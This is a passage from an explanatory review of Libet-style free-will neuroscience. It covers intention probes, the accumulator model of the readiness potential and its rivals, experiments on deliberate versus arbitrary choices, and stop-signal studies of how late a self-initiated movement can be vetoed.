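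This result does not contradict Banks and Isham. Shum and colleagues were testing whether signals from the hand contribute to the decision to move, and they expected numbness to delay that decision. Cold water may make a hand feel numb, but it does not give people false information about when they pressed the key. The test was also mild, and Shum and colleagues think pain may have sped people up while numbness slowed them down.

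Their W times pose another problem for the veto. They come only about 70 ms before the keypress, and even less before the first muscle activity, so Libet's calculation would leave almost no time to cancel.

Results from single experiments differ widely, which is a reason to pool them. In *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) found results largely consistent with Libet's. But they call the evidence "remarkably thin" and consider the estimate of the central time difference, between the start of brain activity and the reported intention, highly uncertain. Pooling also cannot remove an error that all the experiments share. If every participant remembers the intention as closer to the movement than it was, the average will also be too late.

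### Interrupting people before they move

In 2008 Matsuhashi and Hallett introduced a way to study intentions without relying on a clock or on memory of the movement. Participants moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random times. They had to cancel the movement if they were already preparing it when a tone sounded, and otherwise ignore the tone.

The experimenter can then infer the time of the intention from the tones that are missing. A person who hears a tone before she has formed an intention ignores it and moves as usual, but if she has already formed one, she cancels the movement. When the experimenter plots the tones relative to the movements that people did make, tones become rare from the moment when people can report an intention. They become common again just before the movement, when it is too late to stop. Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated that people could report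 an intention from 1420 ms before the movement, more than a second earlier than Libet's W.

To explain the difference, they proposed that awareness of an intention has two thresholds. Once preparation has passed an early "latent" threshold, people can report the intention if someone asks. They notice it without being asked only when preparation reaches a later "spontaneous" threshold. A driver on a familiar road may not be thinking about the next junction, but if a passenger asks, she can say at once that she is about to turn left. On this view, probes measure the early threshold and clock reports measure the later one, so both estimates could be correct.

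In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) question whether the method measures time so directly. It assumes that people can instantly check whether they are preparing to move, and that checking does not disturb the preparation. Suppose an intention forms at −1000 ms and a person needs 300 ms to check. If a tone sounds at −1300 ms, she has no intention yet, but one has formed by the time she finishes checking, so she cancels. The method then places the intention 300 ms too early. If checking disrupts the preparation, the estimate may not correspond to any particular event in an ordinary movement.

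### Two recent studies with opposite results

Probes can also show whether people are aware of the process behind the RP. If they are, a slow negative shift should precede a tone more often when they answer that they were preparing to move. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2019) found this pattern, but two more recent studies conflict with this result. The second is *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026).

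| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24, with 20 in the main EEG analysis | 51 in two experiments, with 26 in the EEG analysis |
| Task | Press the space bar at any time after about 3 seconds | Type as many words as possible from a category, such as animals, in 60 seconds |
| Question after the tone | Were you preparing to move? | Were you about to type your next word? |
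| Failed stops | 24.1% of interrupted trials, analysed separately | Up to 2.4% of responses unclassifiable, often words typed by mistake, and excluded |
| RP before "yes" and "no" | No difference | Stronger before "yes" |
| Estimated time of intention | None | −1081 ms and −1295 ms |

Gavenas and colleagues suspected that the earlier link came from movements that people could no longer stop. In the 2019 experiment, participants had to move immediately if they were preparing to move when a tone sounded. Someone who was already about to press the key and could not stop gave the same response as someone who had checked and found an intention. A full RP would precede these movements and make the average for "yes" trials more negative, even if the other "yes" trials had no RP at all.

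Gavenas and colleagues therefore told participants to hold back from pressing the key whenever they heard a tone, and to answer the question only after that. They counted a trial as a failed stop if the participant pressed the key within 200 ms of the tone. A clear RP preceded these failed stops. The RP did not distinguish the remaining "yes" trials from the "no" trials, and the results were about 11 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. When they put the failed stops back among the "yes" trials, the negative shift was stronger before "yes" answers than before "no" answers, as in 2019.

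The answers were probably not guesses, because participants were seldom unsure and were more likely to say "yes" the longer they had waited. Gavenas and colleagues looked for another signal related to the answers. They found that a rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex, which usually weakens before a movement, was weaker before "yes" than before "no". The difference was significant in their main analysis, but a Bayesian test of the same data favoured neither a difference nor the absence of one.

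They also simulated how people might arrive at an answer. Their data fitted an accumulator model in which people answer according to whether brain activity rises or falls in the 200 ms after the tone. The data were also consistent with answers unrelated to the RP, and Gavenas and colleagues think it more likely that people rely at least partly on some other signal. If people work out the answer after the tone, a "yes" does not show that they were aware of preparing before it.

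Huang and colleagues wanted an action that had a purpose and a question that was easy to answer. Their participants were touch-typists. A tone sometimes interrupted them between words, and the researchers asked whether they had been about to type and, if so, which word. They said "yes" to about half of the tones.

An interrupted word has no actual starting time, so Huang and colleagues estimated when it would have begun from each person's usual pause between words and how that pause lengthened over the minute. They then calculated how the chance of a "yes" rose as that moment approached, and took the point where it reached 50 per cent as the time of the intention. This was −1081 ms in the first experiment (95 per cent confidence interval −1766 to −395 ms) and −1295 ms in the second (−1819 to −771 ms). After they corrected for a bias found in simulations, the estimates moved to about −1.8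 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also recorded EEG in the second experiment. During the last second before the tone, a negative shift resembling the RP was stronger when participants then said "yes". There was also some sign that the brain had already begun to prepare a particular keystroke. Touch typists use a fixed hand for each letter, so the word participants gave showed which hand would have typed its first letter, and activity over the two sides of the brain already differed accordingly. This second finding is weak, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test, and Huang and colleagues call the evidence modest.

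### Possible reasons for the conflict

Failed stops can explain the 2019 result, but they probably explain little of Huang's. Some of Huang's participants typed the next word instead of "yes" or "no", apparently because they could not stop in time, but these responses were few, and Huang and colleagues excluded them. Most tones also came well before the next word. In the second experiment, they sounded on average 0.6 seconds after the previous word, while the usual pause between words was about 2.2 seconds.

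The uncertain time estimates cannot explain the conflict over the RP either, because both teams aligned their recordings to the tone, whose time they knew. The teams did use different baselines for voltage. Gavenas and colleagues used a period at least two seconds earlier. Huang and colleagues used the last 10 ms before the tone, so their measure reflects how much the voltage changed in the final second. But Gavenas and colleagues also compared the slope of the voltage over that second, which does not depend on the baseline, and again found no difference between "yes" and "no".

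The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. Participants in Gavenas's experiment knew in advance which key to press and with which finger, and only had to choose when. Huang's participants first had to think of a word. A word can come to mind before a person starts preparing to type it, so a "yes" might mean that the participant knew what to type next, not that she was preparing to type it. Participants also said "yes" more often near the beginning of the minute, when words come more easily. The negative shift was strongest further forward on the head than the usual RP, and Huang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the prefrontal cortex. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate finding a word from preparing to type it.

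Timing may also have contributed. Huang estimated that the tones that got a "yes" came about 1.1 seconds before the next word on average, and those that got a "no" about 1.4 seconds before it. An RP grows as the movement approaches, so it would be larger before the "yes" tones even if people had no awareness of it. The tones also came so soon after the previous word that the second of EEG before each tone often included the end of typing. Huang and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their result.

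In their data, the shift before the tones was larger than the RP before uninterrupted words. This is puzzling because tones come at varying times before the movement, so averaging around them should blur the RP. Huang and colleagues suggest that tones were more likely to fall in long pauses, which tend to have larger RPs. It is hard to tell whether typing gives people earlier access to their intentions until someone gives the same participants both tasks and analyses them in the same way.

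### The time available for a veto

In the experiment by Gavenas and colleagues, people's reports did not depend on the early RP. This removes one argument for a long veto window, the argument that the early RP reflects an intention people can report, which would give them a second or more to cancel. The result does not change estimates of the window's length, because the researchers did not estimate when people become aware of an intention.

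The participants' behaviour offers more support for the veto. In 27 per cent of the interrupted trials, they reported that they had been preparing to move, but they held back. People can therefore sometimes stop a movement they say they were preparing. However, the participants stopped because they had heard a tone, whereas Libet's veto requires a person to notice the intention and decide against it without a signal.

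Huang's estimates leave much more time for a veto than Libet's. If the last chance to stop comes 200 ms before the action, an intention 1081 or 1295 ms before it leaves about 900 to 1100 ms. For typing, Huang and colleagues put the last chance to stop at 600 to 800 ms before the action, which would leave roughly 300 to 700 ms. That is still several times Libet's 100 ms, though the confidence interval in the first experiment is wide enough to include no time for a veto.

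These figures apply to people who have just been asked what they are about to do. If Matsuhashi and Hallett are right, someone who is not asked notices the intention only when it reaches the later threshold, and so has less time to cancel. The early threshold would be useful to someone with a reason to watch herself, such as a witness choosing her words carefully in court. For people who are not monitoring themselves in this way, estimates of when they become aware of an intention still come from clock reports.

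## The accumulator model: the readiness potential as noise that reaches a threshold

Libet argued that even if the brain commits to a movement only when its activity reaches a threshold, something must start pushing that activity upwards when the readiness potential (RP) begins. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) describe a process in which nothing has to start at that moment. The activity rises and falls all the time, and a smooth RP appears because researchers average only the stretches of activity that ended in a movement.

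### The equation

Accumulator models come from research on perceptual decisions, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In these models, the brain adds up evidence over time and responds once the total reaches a threshold. Weak evidence takes longer to reach the threshold, so people are slower to recognise a shape in fog than in daylight.

Libet's task offers no such evidence, but Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain uses the same mechanism anyway, with random activity in its place:

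x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

The brain commits itself to moving when x crosses a threshold. The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the level of activity in the accumulator, which begins each trial at zero.
- Δt is the time step, here one millisecond.
- I is a constant push towards moving. Schurger and colleagues attribute it to the task, since participants know they have to move at some point. Nobody in their experiment waited longer than 30 seconds.
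- k is the leak. At every step the accumulator loses a fixed proportion of its current level, so a high level drains faster than a low one.
- ξ is a new random number at every step, from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and c sets the strength of this noise.
- √Δt appears because independent random steps partly cancel out, so their sum grows only with the square root of time.

### A worked example

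Schurger and colleagues adjusted I, k and the threshold until the model's waiting times matched those of their participants. They arrived at k = 0.5, I = 0.11 and a threshold of 0.298, with c fixed at 0.1. Time is in seconds, and x has no particular unit.

Without noise, x rises until the leak cancels the push. This happens when k·x = I, so x settles at

I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22

and never reaches the threshold. With noise, x wanders around this level. Its standard deviation, which is roughly its typical distance from the level, is

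c/√(2k) = 0.1/√1 = 0.1

The threshold is therefore (0.298 − 0.22)/0.1 = 0.78 standard deviations above the usual level. If x kept fluctuating as before after crossing the threshold, it would spend about 22 per cent of the time above it. A threshold twice as high would be almost 3.8 standard deviations above the usual level, and x would almost never reach it.

Because the leak is slow, x also depends on its recent past. If x is above 0.22 at some moment, on average 61 per cent of the excess remains one second later and 8 per cent after five seconds. The activity therefore drifts in slow, irregular waves. A wave high enough to reach the threshold comes early on some trials and late on others, so the model produces movements at irregular times even though the push, the leak and the threshold are the same on every trial.

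### How averaging produces a ramp

Schurger and colleagues analysed the simulated activity as researchers analyse an EEG. They found the moment in each trial when x first crossed the threshold, cut out the five seconds before it, aligned these segments at the crossing and averaged them. They inverted the average because the RP is a negative voltage.

At the crossing, x equals the threshold in every trial. A few milliseconds earlier it must have been just below the threshold, because x cannot move far in so short a time. The further back we go, the less we can infer from the crossing about where x was. In one trial it may have been high, dropped and risen again, while in another it may have stayed low until the last half-second.

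The following four trials are invented, but the values are of the size that the model produces.

| | 3 s before crossing | 2 s before | 1 s before | 0.5 s before | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Trial B | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Trial C | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Trial D | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

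None of the four trials climbs steadily, but the average rises smoothly and gets steeper towards the end. No process started two or three seconds before the crossing in any of the trials, though someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that one did. The selection of trials creates this impression. When x rises to 0.29 and falls back, no movement follows, so that rise is never averaged as the run-up to a movement.

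The simulated average closely matched the RP of 14 participants between 3 seconds and 150 ms before they pressed the button (r² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). Schurger and colleagues had chosen the model's parameters from the waiting times alone, and nearby values fitted the RP less well, so the match was not guaranteed. They left out the last 150 ms because they think the brain is already carrying out the movement by then.

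The model could also explain why crayfish show a similar build-up before they start walking. It requires only slow fluctuations in nervous activity, which seem to be common throughout the animal kingdom. The traditional interpretation of the RP would suggest that a crayfish plans its steps a second or two ahead, which seems odd.

### Interrupting people with a click

If the activity fluctuates throughout the trial, it should sometimes be close to the threshold even when no movement is about to happen. Schurger and colleagues tested this by adding unpredictable clicks to Libet's task. Participants still pressed a button whenever they liked, but if they heard a click, they had to press it as fast as possible. If the activity happened to be near the threshold at the click, it would have less far to rise, so the participant should respond faster.

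As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. This difference looked like an RP, although the participants could not have been preparing for a click they did not know was coming.

The participants might, however, have been about to press the button anyway. Schurger and colleagues asked them to say "coincidence" whenever this happened, and excluded those trials, about 4 per cent of the total. Participants might also have become readier to move as each trial went on. The fast responses should then have come later in the trials than the slow ones, but both were spread evenly.

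The experiment had only 13 participants, and some summaries overstate what it shows. Activity before the click affected how quickly people responded, which the traditional interpretation of the RP does not predict. But Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that this result means only that the RP could reflect spontaneous fluctuations. The experiment cannot establish that the same fluctuations trigger movements when there is no click.

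### Early and late decisions

In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues distinguish two accounts of when the brain decides. On the early-decision account, the decision occurs when the RP begins, and the rest of the RP reflects planning and preparation. On the late-decision account, the decision occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 ms before the button press, and most of the RP reflects activity before the decision.

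The late-decision account implies that comparing the start of the RP with W, the reported time of the urge, is meaningless. The start of the RP is a feature of the average across trials, and nothing need have happened at that moment in any single trial. Similarly, if we averaged firms' share prices over the weeks before each reached a record high, the average would rise towards the record, but the firms need not have decided anything on the day it began to rise.

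Schurger and colleagues prefer the late-decision account because it explains more with fewer assumptions. An early decision would leave an unexplained delay of up to a second or more between deciding on a simple movement and making it. It would also be hard to explain why attempts to predict movement in real time by detecting the RP in single trials have done only modestly better than chance. If the RP comes from fluctuations that often approach the threshold and fall back, we would expect false alarms.

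The pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord abruptly becomes more excitable in the last 100 ms before the muscle contracts, and researchers have found no earlier change in its excitability. This also gives the accumulator model some support, because something decisive seems to happen late. But the brain could instead be carrying out a decision it made earlier.

The argument from W is weaker. Participants in the 2012 experiment reported their urge at −152 ms on average, close to the supposed time of the threshold crossing, and Schurger and colleagues infer that people time their decisions fairly accurately. But a beep or a delayed video image can shift the reported time by tens of milliseconds, and W has ranged from −200 to −70 ms across versions of the task, so a match at −150 ms is weak evidence.

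Other late-decision models don't require noise to accumulate. In one, the motor system is slightly more excitable when the brain's slow voltage waves are negative, so spontaneous movements tend to start then. In another, people silently rehearse the movement from time to time, and a rehearsal triggers it when it coincides with a favourable fluctuation. Both would produce an RP when trials are averaged, so evidence for a late decision does not necessarily support the 2012 equation.

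### Predictions from brain scans and single neurons

Studies that predict people's choices before they report deciding support the early-decision account. In 2008 Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict a free choice between two buttons several seconds in advance. The predictions were statistically better than chance, but Schurger and colleagues describe them as only marginally better than a random guess, which would be right half the time.

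Such a result is compatible with a late decision. If someone orders coffee slightly more often than tea, a friend can predict her order with better than even odds before she has looked at the menu. Brain activity several seconds before a choice may similarly bias the choice without determining it.

An accumulator can build up for seconds without having reached a decision, so a longer build-up does not show that the decision was made earlier either. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* used brain scans to trace increases in activity several seconds before self-initiated movements, in sensory and association areas as well as motor areas. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, predicted movements seconds ahead.

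The strongest predictions come from single neurons. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1019 neurons in twelve patients who moved a finger whenever they chose. More and more neurons changed their firing rate over about 1500 ms before the reported decision (W). From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a computer could detect the coming decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 ms before W. With 512 neurons from several frontal regions, according to The Hospitalist, it succeeded in nearly 90 per cent of trials 500 ms before W and in more than 70 per cent 1000 ms before W.

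These figures are far above the accuracy of the brain scans, but they do not mean that anyone could have predicted a patient's decision by watching their brain. The computer combined neurons from different patients as though they belonged to one brain. Its task was also easier than real-time prediction, because it had to tell whether a short piece of a recording came from early in the trial or from shortly before the decision, and guessing would be right half the time.

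Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene argue that their model would produce the same result. Every recording in the analysis ended in a movement, so the activity must have been near the threshold at the end and was probably further away earlier. A computer can learn that difference even if random fluctuations took the activity to the threshold. To show that the brain had already decided, one would need to check whether the same pattern also occurs in the long stretches without movement.

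Of the 760 cells that Fried and colleagues recorded in the medial frontal lobe, they list 55 that increased their firing rate and 73 that decreased it, so most did neither. According to the 2021 review, the build-up is also hard to see in recordings of individual trials. Fried and colleagues themselves proposed a model in which the will to move arises when a change in firing rate crosses a threshold. Their data are evidence of early brain activity related to the movement, but not necessarily of an early decision.

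Variation between trials provides a different argument for early preparation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had participants wait for a target on a screen. In some blocks, participants could skip the wait whenever they wanted, and in others they skipped only when instructed. The EEG became more similar from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so before self-chosen ones, as if the brain were preparing in a consistent way.

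The 2012 model could reproduce this drop in variability only if the noise became weaker before a self-chosen action. This added assumption is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing systematic happens before the threshold. Schurger and colleagues reply in their review that such a drop before an event is no better proof of preparation than the RP was.

### A rival model without fluctuations

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) raise the most detailed objections to the model in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. They argue that other researchers treat the model as better established than it is, but they do not want to restore Libet's argument. Schurger advised them as a critic while they worked on the paper.

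They point out that nobody has measured the fluctuations that supposedly cause the RP. Schurger and colleagues inferred them from averages, and an EEG picks up so many other fluctuations that it may be impossible to establish a direct link in single trials.

The linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which x does not fluctuate during a trial, also fits these averages. Chance acts only at the start of each trial, when it sets a starting level and a rate of increase. After that, x rises to the threshold in a straight line, and a steeper line produces a shorter wait.

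Averaging these straight lines backwards from the threshold crossing also produces a curve like the RP. The steep lines come from short trials, so they soon drop out of the average. Only shallow lines remain further back, so the average flattens there. The ballistic model also explains the click test, because if x is already high when the click comes, it has only a little further to rise.

Bogler and colleagues call this an early-decision model because the waiting time is fixed as soon as the trial starts, often many seconds before the movement. But it does not support Libet's version of an early decision, because nothing special happens when the RP begins. If the ballistic model is right, the start of the RP is still the wrong event to compare with W.

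Some evidence from animals also suggests that the timing of an action is partly settled in advance. In *Neural antecedents of self-initiated actions in secondary motor cortex*, Murakami, Vicente and colleagues recorded neurons in rats that could wait for a delayed tone or give up. The activity of one group of neurons rose to a constant level before the rats gave up, as an accumulator's would. Schurger and colleagues count this in favour of their model. But Bogler and colleagues note that the neurons whose activity predicted the waiting time mostly did so around the start of the trial, long before that rise. They think this early activity might reflect something like the rat's expectation of when the tone would come.

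### Push and noise

Bogler and colleagues also object to the common claim that noise makes the decision in the 2012 model. In the worked example, the push adds I·T to the accumulator over T seconds, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about c·√T. The noise is larger at first, but the push overtakes it after about 0.8 seconds. After five seconds, the push has added 0.55, and the noise has typically added or subtracted about 0.22.

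In their simulations, the push had added an average of 0.7 by the time x reached the threshold, while the noise had added a net average of zero. They compare this to a strong person leaning on a stuck door while a weak person rattles it. The door opens during a rattle, but most of the force comes from the strong person.

The comparison of averages is somewhat misleading, because noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative averages zero however strong it is. Bogler and colleagues accept that the noise explains all the variation in waiting times. Which factor matters more depends on what one wants to explain. The push mainly explains why a participant moves within half a minute at all, and the noise explains why she moves now and not two seconds later.

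Their correction matters more for the idea that the push first brings x close to the threshold and the noise then carries it across. After five seconds, x has reached about 90 per cent of its final level on average, but by then it has crossed the threshold in 52.7 per cent of trials. Push and noise therefore act together from the beginning. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) presents a later version of the model that uses more realistic noise with a longer memory. In that version, the push is strong enough to reach the threshold without noise, because x would settle at 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, which is above the threshold of 0.126.

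Bogler and colleagues suggest that the push might be the gradual build-up of an intention to move. They also note that calling the fluctuations in a model "noise" may only mean that researchers do not know their causes. The fluctuations could be random or could result from earlier brain activity that nobody has identified. They consider it an open question whether the decision happens early or late.

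### Ramps in simulated neurons

One weakness of the 2012 model is that x is an abstract quantity, with no account of how neurons could produce it. In 2024 Gavenas and colleagues simulated a network of neurons that communicate by brief impulses. The neurons formed strongly connected clusters that competed with one another, and slow connections between neurons helped the most active cluster remain dominant for a while. Activity in the network sometimes rose slowly and spontaneously, beginning about two seconds before it crossed a threshold.

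The simulation also predicts that neurons that ramp up together will already fire in a related way before the ramp begins, because they belong to the same cluster. Gavenas and colleagues found this pattern in recordings from the human medial frontal cortex.

This partly answers the objection that the fluctuations are hypothetical, since it shows how a network could generate them and connects the mechanism to real neurons. It does not rule out the ballistic model or show whether such ramps cause people to move. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz warns that researchers are biased towards seeing a causal mechanism where there may be only a correlation (Medical Xpress, 2024). His warning applies to the late-decision account as well as to Libet's. In *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025) found slow ramps in a simulation of frontal and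 temporal areas, but they still describe the debate as ongoing.

### Choices with consequences

Random fluctuations may determine when people move in Libet's task because people have no reason to prefer any moment. If so, the RP might disappear when people do have reasons. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested this with charitable donations in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). Eighteen participants saw the names of two non-profit organisations at a time and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In some blocks they chose which organisation would receive $1000. In others both organisations received $500 whichever key they pressed, so the choice was arbitrary.

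The participants took 2.33 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 0.99 seconds when it did not. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for arbitrary choices, which is close to chance.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear RP before the arbitrary choices but no reliable RP before the deliberate ones. In 14 of the 18 participants, the voltage sloped significantly downwards in the last second before an arbitrary choice. Only five showed this before a deliberate choice, and the average slope was about a seventh as steep.

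The evidence that the RP was completely absent is less firm. With the original baseline for the voltage, a Bayesian test was inconclusive about whether there was a small RP or none. With a baseline just before the movement, the data were about three times more probable if there was no RP than if there was one. Maoz and colleagues write that it was absent "or at least strongly diminished".

The difference in speed did not explain this result. When Maoz and colleagues compared the faster of each person's deliberate choices (1.63 seconds on average) with the slower of their arbitrary ones (1.40 seconds), the RP still appeared only before the arbitrary choices. Eye movements did not explain the result either. A separate signal from the motor cortex, which reflects the preparation of one hand rather than the other, was the same for both kinds of choice, so the participants seem to have prepared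 the movement itself in a similar way.

To explain the result, Maoz and colleagues extended the 2012 model. One pair of accumulators, in the supplementary motor area, was driven mostly by noise and determined the arbitrary choices. A second pair, in an unspecified "Region X", compared the value of the two organisations and determined the deliberate choices. In this model, the electrode over the supplementary motor area records a ramp only when the accumulators in that area determine the choice.

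The explanation for the missing RP thus assumes that the brain weighs values elsewhere. An accumulator in Region X would also ramp up to its threshold, but the electrode would not pick it up. The 2021 review instead describes a single mechanism that handles both kinds of choice, with noise taking over when reasons are lacking. *Voluntary action as problem-solving* gives some support to the idea that the systems overlap. When its 26 participants worked out their own solutions to a puzzle, brain scans showed activity in many of the regions involved in simple voluntary movements, including the pre-supplementary motor area. However, activity in the same region does not show that the same process takes place there.

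The donation experiment weakens Libet's argument whichever model is right. If the RP marked the brain's unconscious decision in general, it should have appeared before both kinds of choice. Libet's generalisation from wrist flicks to all voluntary acts therefore loses much of its support, especially for the choices people usually have to answer for. But the experiment does not show that the deliberate choices were conscious from the start, because participants did not report when they became aware of deciding.

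### The intention that sets up the process

The accumulator has to be set up first, since activity does not drift towards a flick of the wrist in someone who has never heard of the experiment. In *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019), Brass, Furstenberg and Mele argue that participants prepare the process when they consciously accept the instructions and form a conditional intention, roughly to press the button when the right internal state arises. This intention determines which movement the accumulator can trigger and enables it to do so. Noise then helps to determine when the movement occurs.

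On this view, a conscious intention contributes to every movement in the experiment, but minutes before the movement rather than at W. Similarly, someone who agrees to let a coin decide which film to see still controls her evening. She decided to go to the cinema and left the choice of film to chance because she did not care about it.

If the push in the worked example comes from the participant's willingness to do the task, losing that willingness reduces I to zero. The activity then settles around zero instead of 0.22, and the threshold is almost three standard deviations away instead of 0.78. A movement would take a very long time to occur, and the participant would not need to veto anything. The model does not establish that I depends on a conscious intention, since Schurger and colleagues obtained its value by fitting waiting times. But it describes a way of controlling movements in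 advance that Libet's choice between starting and cancelling leaves out.

The argument has limits. Unconscious brain activity may have preceded the participants' decision to accept the instructions, and nobody recorded their brain activity at that moment. Libet could also reply that he was asking about the intention to act now, not a general plan to move at some point. And people do many things they did not intend beforehand, such as snapping at a colleague, and the account of Brass and colleagues offers no conscious starting point for these actions.

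### What remains of Libet's inference

Libet's argument depends on the premise that the start of the RP marks the brain's decision. The accumulator model removes the reason for accepting this premise, since an average RP would look much the same if the brain had decided nothing until the last 150 ms before the movement. The model doesn't refute the premise, because the data also fit other models. But without a reason to accept it, we can't use the 350 ms between the start of the RP and W to measure how far consciousness lags behind the decision.

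Defenders of free will may differ over whether to welcome this model, depending on what they think free will is. Schurger and colleagues expect that some incompatibilists will be content if the noise is truly undetermined. Agent-causal theorists, who hold that the person herself must be the uncaused source of a free act, are unlikely to accept noise as that source. Some compatibilists may also dislike the idea that noise triggers an action, but most can accept it where the person has no reason to choose one moment over another.

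The model also does not show that people consciously decide to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene distinguish the "neural decision to move now", meaning the crossing of the threshold, from the conscious feeling of deciding. The crossing might cause the feeling, the feeling might contribute to the crossing, or something else might cause both. The 2021 review cites an experiment in which hypnotised people moved a wrist without conscious intention, and their averaged brain activity still showed an RP. This suggests that the process can finish without awareness.

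If the threshold crossing is unconscious and awareness follows it, Libet's basic worry still applies, but over a shorter interval. The brain would commit to the movement some tens of milliseconds before the person knew about it, instead of several hundred. Clock reports are too imprecise to show whether this happens.

A late decision also changes what a veto would have to stop. In Libet's account, the person cancels a process that has been under way for half a second. In the accumulator model, there is no decision to cancel until x crosses the threshold, and if x never crosses it, there is no movement to veto. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene allow for a veto after the crossing, which they compare to tipping over the first domino in a row when someone could still remove a later one in time. The 2021 review argues that such a veto would come too late. It would have to act after the crossing, which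 happens about 150 ms before the button press and about 100 ms before the muscle becomes active.

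## How late an action can be stopped

Whether a veto comes too late depends on how long people need to stop a movement. Psychologists first measured this time with movements people make in response to a signal. Later researchers applied the method to movements people start when they choose.

### Stopping as a race

In a stop-signal task, people press a button as quickly as they can after a go signal, such as an arrow on a screen. On some trials a stop signal follows shortly afterwards, and they must try not to press. In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan described this as a race. The go signal starts a process that leads to the press, the stop signal starts a process that cancels it, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. A person succeeds in stopping if

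D + S < R

where D is the time from the go signal to the stop signal, S is the stop-signal reaction time, meaning the time the person needs to cancel the response, and R is the time at which the response would have begun. The latest moment at which a stop signal can succeed is therefore R − S.

Researchers have to infer S, because a successful stop leaves no movement to time. Suppose that a woman's response times on ten trials without a stop signal are 380, 410, 430, 450, 470, 490, 510, 540, 580 and 640 ms. When a stop signal comes 250 ms after the go signal, she fails to stop on 40 per cent of trials. The model assumes that the stop signal does not change the speed of the going process, so the responses she fails to stop should be her fastest 40 per cent, which take up to about 450 ms. The stopping process must then have finished at about 450 ms, and S is 450 − 250 = 200 ms. Her average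 response begins at 490 ms, so a stop signal must come by 290 ms to prevent it.

A self-chosen movement has no go signal, but we can apply the same rule by counting back from movement onset. A stop signal succeeds if it comes more than S before onset. S varies from trial to trial, so the limit is not sharp. If S averages 200 ms with a standard deviation of 40 ms, a stop signal succeeds about 98 per cent of the time when it comes 280 ms before onset, half the time at 200 ms, and about 2 per cent of the time at 120 ms.

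This limit includes the time a person needs to perceive the stop signal, so the going process itself may be interruptible until later. Osman, Kornblum and Meyer (1986), in *The Point of No Return in Choice Reaction Time*, used the race model to study the last stretch of a response, which they called "ballistic" because it can no longer be stopped. They found that repeating the same pairing of signal and response affected this stretch. Other researchers doubt that the brain has a ballistic stage, because stop signals can interrupt a movement even as the muscles start to carry it out.

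### A duel with a computer

To test how late a self-chosen movement can be stopped, an experimenter has to give the stop signal shortly before an unannounced movement. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) used a computer that searched the EEG for a readiness potential (RP) and turned on a red light when it found one. They presented the task as a duel between the participant and the computer. The fullest account is in Schultze-Kraft's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016).

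Participants sat with their right foot just in front of a pedal on the floor. When a circle on the screen turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the circle turned red. They won a point for pressing on green and lost one for pressing on red. They also earned a bonus that grew with the number of successful presses and the time they waited, which discouraged immediate presses. Electrodes on the calf recorded movement onset, and the pedal went down 316 ms later on average. The researchers chose foot movements because these produce larger RPs than hand movements.

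Twelve people started the experiment, but two left after the first stage because their RPs were so small that the computer could hardly detect them. The other ten completed all three stages, averaging 326 trials each.

In stage I, the light turned red at a random time between 2 and 18.5 seconds after the trial started. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories, on each person's EEG. It learned to distinguish the 1.2 seconds before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before the start of a trial. In stage II, the classifier checked the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG every 10 ms and turned the light red when it resembled the EEG before a movement. Participants did not know about this change. Before stage III, the researchers told them that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable.

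In a randomly chosen 40 per cent of the trials in stages II and III, the computer recorded the time of its prediction but left the light green. These "silent" trials always ended with a press, so they showed when the computer would have interrupted movements that people went on to make.

The other trials had four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Stage I (random) | Stage II (predictive) | Stage III (predictive, participants informed) |
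|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed within a second of the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Calf muscle became active after the red light, but no press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| No visible movement after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

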